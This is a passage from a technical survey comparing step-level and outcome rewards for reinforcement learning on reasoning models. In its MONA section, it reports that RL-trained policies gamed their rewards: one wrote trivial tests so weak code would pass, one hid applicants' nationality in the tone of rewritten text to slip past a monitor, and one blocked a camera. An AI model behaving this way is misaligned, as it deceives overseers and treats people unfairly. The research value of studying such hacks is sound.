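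One of their comparisons suggests that this extra bonus for right answers matters a lot. In a variant called global centering, the trainer subtracts the whole group's average from every step score. Two rollouts with the same outcome then differ by exactly as much as under PROGRS, but right answers get a smaller bonus. With four rollouts per problem, global centering reached 63.8% on MATH-500 and PROGRS reached 74.1%. If the settings were otherwise the same, the ranking of rollouts within each outcome can't explain this gap. Gan and colleagues also improved accuracy by increasing the advantage of correct rollouts on hard problems, and they used no step scores. A control run with a fixed bonus for right answers would show how much the step scores add.

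The advantage was less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS beat the stronger outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%), OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, but did worse on both AIME exams and on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%). The comparison counts rollouts but not the computation used to run the PRM, a model several times larger than the smaller policy.

In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues describe three other methods that make the step score depend on the outcome. Posterior-GRPO, for code generation, adds a process reward only if the program passes its tests. PAPO uses process scores only to compare correct responses with one another. PROF filters the rollouts before the update, keeping right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones. In the four-rollout example, PROF might keep only the first and the last. The policy would then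 get no reward for the unsound right answer and no penalty for the mostly sound wrong one.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets good steps make up for a wrong answer. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* uses the reward

R = α × outcome reward + (1 − α) × process reward

where α is the weight of the final answer. The best mix in its experiments was 0.2 for the outcome and 0.8 for the process, which the table at the start of the section also uses. The unsound right answer gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the mostly sound wrong answer gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The right answer comes out ahead only if α is above about 0.29.

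Reinforcing the wrong answer makes sense if its four good steps really are good. In the credit assignment example, where a dropped minus sign spoiled a solution after seven sound steps, GRPO penalized all seven. A weighted sum would give that rollout a fairly high reward. But the sum is still a single number for the whole rollout, so it would reinforce the sign error too.

The experiments used small models with 100 million parameters, pretrained from scratch on synthetic word problems. A program generated each problem from a graph showing which quantities depend on which others. The graph also provided a complete and correct solution, so another program could parse the model's answer and check each quantity, including its value and the quantities used to compute it. The process reward was the share of the graph's quantities that the model got right. Padding an answer can't raise this share,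 because the graph fixes the number of quantities.

The models were pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14. On harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, adding the process reward raised first-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5 points over the outcome reward alone. The models also made fewer structural errors, such as leaving out quantities or using the wrong ones.

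The result is good evidence that step rewards can help when the checker is perfect. It doesn't show how much they improve final-answer accuracy, because the experiment counted a solution as correct only if every step was also right. A policy trained on outcomes alone would lose points for every right answer with a bad step, while the process reward trained the policy on part of what the test measured. The models could not have seen the test problems in pretraining, so the experiment avoids a common problem with benchmarks.

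A process reward can have a large effect even when its weight is small. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong and have step scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. With a process weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as with a weight of 0.9. On problems that the policy always fails, the step scores therefore determine the whole update, whatever their weight. PROGRS avoids this by normalizing the outcome reward before adding the step bonus.

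### Requiring every step to be valid

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* also tests a stricter rule, which acts as a gate:

R = outcome reward if every step is valid, and 0 otherwise

This removes all reward for false positives, and it also improved accuracy in the experiments. The final answer is one of the quantities in the solution graph, so a solution with every quantity right must also have the right answer. With a perfect checker, the gate is therefore a reward for flawless reasoning, and the separate answer check adds almost nothing.

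The gate gives no credit for partial progress, so it makes a sparse reward sparser. Suppose the policy gets the right answer in 10% of rollouts but reasons soundly in only 2%. With 16 rollouts per group, the share of groups with no success rises from 19% under the outcome reward to 72% under the gate. A gate is most likely to work on problems like those in the experiments, which were hard for the model but solvable.

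A gate also needs a very accurate step checker. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent, a sound ten-step solution passes only 60% of the time, and a sound 100-step solution passes 0.6% of the time. Under the weighted sum, the same checker would lower each solution's process reward by only 5% on average. Gates therefore work poorly for long chains of thought unless the checker almost never rejects a valid step.

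### Rewarding actions without their distant consequences

All these rules use the final outcome to decide the reward for everything the policy did earlier. This can be harmful in agent tasks, where an early action may set up a later hack. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose not passing the later rewards back at all. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two training objectives for an action are:

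ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens afterwards. The overseer can look far ahead, but the training objective covers only the current action. An action is usually a whole turn, such as writing a set of tests, so it may contain many lines of reasoning.

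In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote test cases and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 0.5 points on the thorough tests and 1 point on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with both rewards, so it favors trivial tests by 2 points to 1.5. MONA credits the tests only with their own reward, so trivial tests earn no more than thorough ones.

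With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write simple tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA policy earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each turn, so step-level rewards alone did not prevent the hack. Ordinary training still passed the reward for the code back to the choice of tests.

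In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one case, it described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the text. The MONA policy scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

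In the third, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task as soon as it detected a box going in. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could earn reward for both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. The hack returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from the rewritten application and based the approval on that decision. The policy learned to write text that led the copy to use nationality. They therefore rule out step scores based on what happens after the step, including Math-Shepherd's labels, which depend on whether continuations from the step reach the right answer. Those labels help with credit assignment because they carry the outcome back to earlier steps, which MONA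 is meant to prevent.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single action. In the coding task, the policy could still hard-code the expected outputs of the tests. A chain of thought followed by an answer normally counts as one action, so MONA would change little in ordinary mathematics training unless an overseer approved smaller pieces of the reasoning.

The drawback of MONA is that the policy can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a mistake. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, whose hacks developers could still mostly detect and fix. They proposed it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

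A learned overseer may add another cost. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with a trained classifier:

| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval mostly failed at the task. But it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low success rate may reflect too little training. An agent this weak also has little chance of finding the hack, so the 0% result is weak evidence of safety.

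### DeepSeek-R1's rejection of process reward models

The strongest evidence from practice against adding step rewards is that DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models and dropped them. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists them among its unsuccessful attempts and gives several reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labeling does not scale. Process reward models can also lead to reward hacking, and retraining them takes compute.

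DeepSeek-AI still considered PRMs useful for choosing among finished responses and for guiding a search, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. The paper gives no figures for these attempts and doesn't say which PRM it used or how it combined the scores with the answer check. These objections to trained models that score individual steps don't rule out other checks on reasoning, and the company later trained a model to grade whole proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

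Experiments with PAPO support part of this account. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, training on PRM scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. Multiplying the PRM score by the outcome reward ensured that wrong answers received no reward, but the gains over outcome-only training were small and inconsistent.

### A null result on deductive reasoning

Step rewards can also fail when the task provides exact intermediate values. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements comparing prices. In the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. About half the puzzles had no valid derivation, and the model was supposed to recognize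 this.

The researchers tried many kinds of process reward. They divided the reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored the steps with a language model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, or entropy-based measures. They also tried rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately, and giving the reasoning a weighted mix of both rewards. None of these designs produced a useful learning signal for any model on either task.

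The paper reports no figures for these runs, so it is unclear how close any of them came or how well the team tuned them. The result is still informative because the search was broad. It also illustrates DeepSeek-AI's point about defining steps, because a reward that seemed reasonable for prices did not carry over to logical rules.

The step rewards may have failed on the price puzzles because a policy can always answer "Unknown", which is right for half the puzzles and requires no reasoning. Before training, the models solved at most 0.7% of the puzzles that had an answer, so "Unknown" earned far more reward than trying to solve the puzzle. Under outcome-only GRPO, all three models ended up giving that answer every time. Once every rollout in a group does this, the rewards are equal and learning stops. A step reward would have had to make failed attempts more rewarding than answering "Unknown"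 and being right half the time.

### Mixed results on school mathematics

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared a range of weights directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, whose reference solutions include the intermediate calculations. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched these calculations, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. GPT-4o also judged the reasoning on 45 of the test questions:

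| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning on 45 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 process, 0.9 outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0.5 process, 0.5 outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward gave the best accuracy, ten points above the outcome reward. It still partly rewarded the final answer, because the last calculation in a reference solution is normally the answer. It also used much more information than an answer key contains.

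Process-only training made the reasoning worse, however. The process-only model had the lowest shares of valid reasoning and matching steps, and its solutions differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for outcome-only training. Its solutions often contained repeated or contradictory steps. These results contradict the abstract, which says that process-only training gave more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference. A model can evidently match the numbers in a reference solution without reasoning well. Adding a small outcome reward was associated with much better reasoning and a drop in accuracy of under three points.

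The mix with the least process reward did worse than the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. The result could also be due to chance, since they ran each condition only once and repeated runs often differ by a few points. The ten-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, but that result also needs to be replicated.

### Possible reasons for the different results

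Step rewards gave the clearest gains in experiments where a program checked the steps against a known solution. Learned PRMs have done less well. PURE and the repaired scores of Gao and colleagues each gained less than two points over outcome-only training. PROGRS gained more, but lost its advantage on MATH-500 without centering. The main exception is the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues, which is not designed to measure whether steps are valid.

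Step rewards can fail even with an accurate checker. Liu and colleagues could match intermediate values exactly in the price puzzles but saw no benefit. Their models almost never solved these puzzles at the start. In the synthetic word problems, by contrast, pretraining had taught the models every operation they needed, and the training problems were only slightly longer than those they already knew. On GSM8K, the model could answer a third of the questions before training. Step rewards may therefore help most when the policy can already carry out the individual steps but often fails to combine them.

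The evidence on model size is limited. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-AI worked at a far larger scale and rejected PRMs. PROGRS became less consistent when the policy grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the PRM stayed the same size. The policy had caught up with the PRM, so the PRM's ability relative to the policy's may matter more than the policy's size alone. An experiment that enlarged both models together could separate these two explanations.

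Weak baselines could account for some of the gains. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues used the same settings for PROGRS and for outcome-only training, as did Palandye and colleagues for their five rewards. This keeps the comparison simple, but sparse and dense rewards may work best with different learning rates. The choice of model also matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, even random rewards greatly raised a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, so a five-point gain on that benchmark by a model from the same family needs confirmation elsewhere.

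A fair baseline would also have a worked solution for every problem, which a developer can use without scoring any steps. In the method that succeeded on the price puzzles, Liu and colleagues kept the outcome reward and added the correct solution to each group of five rollouts as a sixth. If the policy's five attempts all fail, the added solution gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failure gets −0.45, so the group still provides a signal. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% accuracy this way, compared with 50% for ordinary GRPO. The other two models improved less, to 60.6% and 65.7%.
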